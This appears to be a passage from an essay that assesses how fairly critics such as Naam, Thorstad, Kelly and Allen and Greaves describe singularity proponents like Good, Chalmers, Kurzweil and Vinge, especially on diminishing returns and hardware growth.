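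Naam's complaint about infinity is less fair to Kurzweil. In the Gizmodo interview, Naam defines a singularity in mathematics as a "divide-by-zero moment" and says that smarter-than-human AI would not be one. Kurzweil had explained the mathematical term in almost the same way in 2001, but added that real growth rates would stay finite. He told Kelly in 2006 that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past from outside. Naam's objection fits the equations of Solomonoff and Bostrom, which reach infinity at a finite date, but both said their equations would stop applying before then.

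### Diminishing returns and hardware

Good is the clearest example of a proponent who overlooked diminishing returns. Critics who accuse proponents of ignoring the problem would be right about him, and could quote his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Thorstad writes that "Chalmers must deny that growth rates will diminish", with the qualification "at least until many iterations of self-improvement have elapsed". This is accurate about Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Without the qualification, it would suggest that Chalmers has to reject diminishing returns altogether. Chalmers's conclusion is slightly more robust than the thesis, since it could still hold if gains shrank very slowly.

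Chalmers can also accept diminishing returns in the economist's sense, because his thesis concerns the size of each gain, not how much research it takes. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last but takes 20 percent more research to design, research productivity falls but the thesis still holds. If each generation also works twice as fast as the last, as in Chalmers's most extreme example, it designs its successor in 60 percent of the time its own design took.

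Thorstad also omits that Chalmers himself called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. Thorstad says one might expect an extended argument against diminishing growth, and objects that Chalmers offers only a few lines. Someone who knew Chalmers only through Thorstad's paper could conclude that he had never considered the problem. Thorstad is still right that the comparison between Turing and an average person is a weak answer to it.

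Thorstad correctly notes that Davidson and Roodman build falling research productivity into their models, whereas other critics write as if the proponents were unaware of it. He says that the two "concede this point", which is true but could mislead, because both models can still produce explosive growth. He mentions this result only much later in the paper, when he writes that rapid progress in AI leads to runaway growth in leading economic theories and cites Roodman.

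Critics say that proponents expect intelligence to rise in step with hardware, which is partly true of Kurzweil. Kelly wrote that Kurzweil compared neurons with transistors to find the point at which "computer intelligence will exceed human intelligence". Kurzweil called Kelly's description an oversimplification. He had used four methods to estimate the computing needed to reproduce the brain, with results between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and had analysed the software separately. In 2001 he had already written that matching the brain's computing capacity would not automatically produce human-level ability.

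But the same essay predicts that by the end of the century machine intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times" more powerful than human intelligence. Such a number could hardly come from anything but growth in computing power. Kurzweil's dates for when machines will match one human brain, and then every brain on Earth, also come only from projected hardware growth. Kelly left out the software, but he correctly described how Kurzweil reached those dates.

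Thorstad treats Bostrom's example as a mistaken reading of history, although it begins with the word "Suppose". His reading is partly fair, since Bostrom did say that his assumption was roughly in line with past progress. But Thorstad argues against him with transistor counts, which measure only hardware, while Bostrom's assumed doubling every 18 months covers both hardware and software.

### The press version

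Markoff's sentence about Vinge uses nearly the same word as Vinge, who in 1993 called the singularity an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. Vinge meant that governments could not stop it if it was possible at all, and in the same essay he described how stalled hardware progress might make it impossible. Markoff repeats the claim of inevitability but leaves out the condition that the singularity be possible, which is the part that concerns diminishing returns.

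### Kurzweil on his critics

Kurzweil complained in 2001 that most long-range forecasts assume progress will continue at its present rate. He called this the "intuitive linear view" and said people hold it because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. His 2005 book repeated the complaint, according to *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*.

Kurzweil had at least one good example of critics assuming a constant rate of progress. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speed of the time, but it finished slightly early because sequencing got so much faster. His other example is less convincing. A Nobel Prize winner had said at a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, and Kurzweil answered that a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take only 25. But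 he doesn't report how the scientist arrived at a hundred years, so he may only be guessing that the scientist assumed a constant rate.

The charge does not fit the main critics of the singularity. Lanier wrote that "there are exponential phenomena at work, of course", and that technology and productivity had grown exponentially since the 1960s. He doubted that such growth would last or that it all led to one point. He noted that some forces working against progress grow exponentially too, such as a population that uses up the gains from better farming.

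Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, also uses a curve and does not assume that progress continues in a straight line. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, which readers can dispute. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 percent, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

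Thorstad says that performance in chess and weather forecasting has improved linearly, but this finding is about diminishing returns to computing power. He also argues that steady exponential growth may be too slow for the singularity, because intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold. Kurzweil responds to the linear view by saying that progress is exponential, which does not address these critics' arguments.

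### Why the descriptions go wrong

Some of the confusion comes from the word "returns". *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a post on the political blog The Dish, presents the dispute as a pair of quotations. Kurzweil says that "returns" such as chip speed and cost-effectiveness increase exponentially, and Allen and Greaves answer that understanding the brain is "getting harder as we learn more". Both claims could be true despite appearing to conflict, because Kurzweil is describing how good the technology is at each date, and Allen and Greaves are describing how much work the next step takes.

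Critics also tend to write about "the singularity" as if its proponents all held the same view. Allen and Greaves say that futurists such as Vinge and Kurzweil use the term because "they believe it is impossible to predict" what happens afterwards. That is close to Vinge's view, but Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that we can make "meaningful statements" about life after the singularity, and in 2006 that seeing past it was "difficult rather than impossible".

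In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Loeb (2015) makes a similar mistake. He summarises the idea as exponential growth in electronics plus exponential growth in brain science, followed by "Shake well and extrapolate". This is a rude but recognisable summary of Kurzweil's 2001 essay. Loeb then says the result is humans putting themselves out of business, and groups Kurzweil with James Barrat, who wrote a book warning that AI could end the human era. Kurzweil expected nearly the opposite, that people would merge with their machines and civilisation would remain human.

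Such mix-ups affect the argument about diminishing returns because each proponent needs a different reply. Evidence that Moore's law is ending is a problem for someone who relies on a single technology, but Kurzweil predicted that it would end. Evidence that research productivity is falling is a serious objection to Good, but Roodman's model already includes that decline. Defenders of Good can't answer that objection by citing Roodman's equation for diminishing returns.

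A critic's accuracy is hardest to judge when a proponent raises an objection but does little to answer it. Vinge described how software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware, but gave no reason to think it would improve faster. A critic who says he ignored the problem is wrong, as is a defender who cites the passage as an answer.

Kurzweil could reasonably complain that Allen had not responded to *The Singularity Is Near*. But Allen and Greaves object that each advance takes more research than the last, and Kurzweil does not name this objection among the criticisms he says he wrote the book to answer. Those he names include the end of Moore's law, software that is "stuck in the mud", and the complexity of the brain. Neither the book's argument that the brain's design is fairly simple nor its mathematical appendix answers the objection, so Allen and Greaves could have read the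 whole book and still made it.
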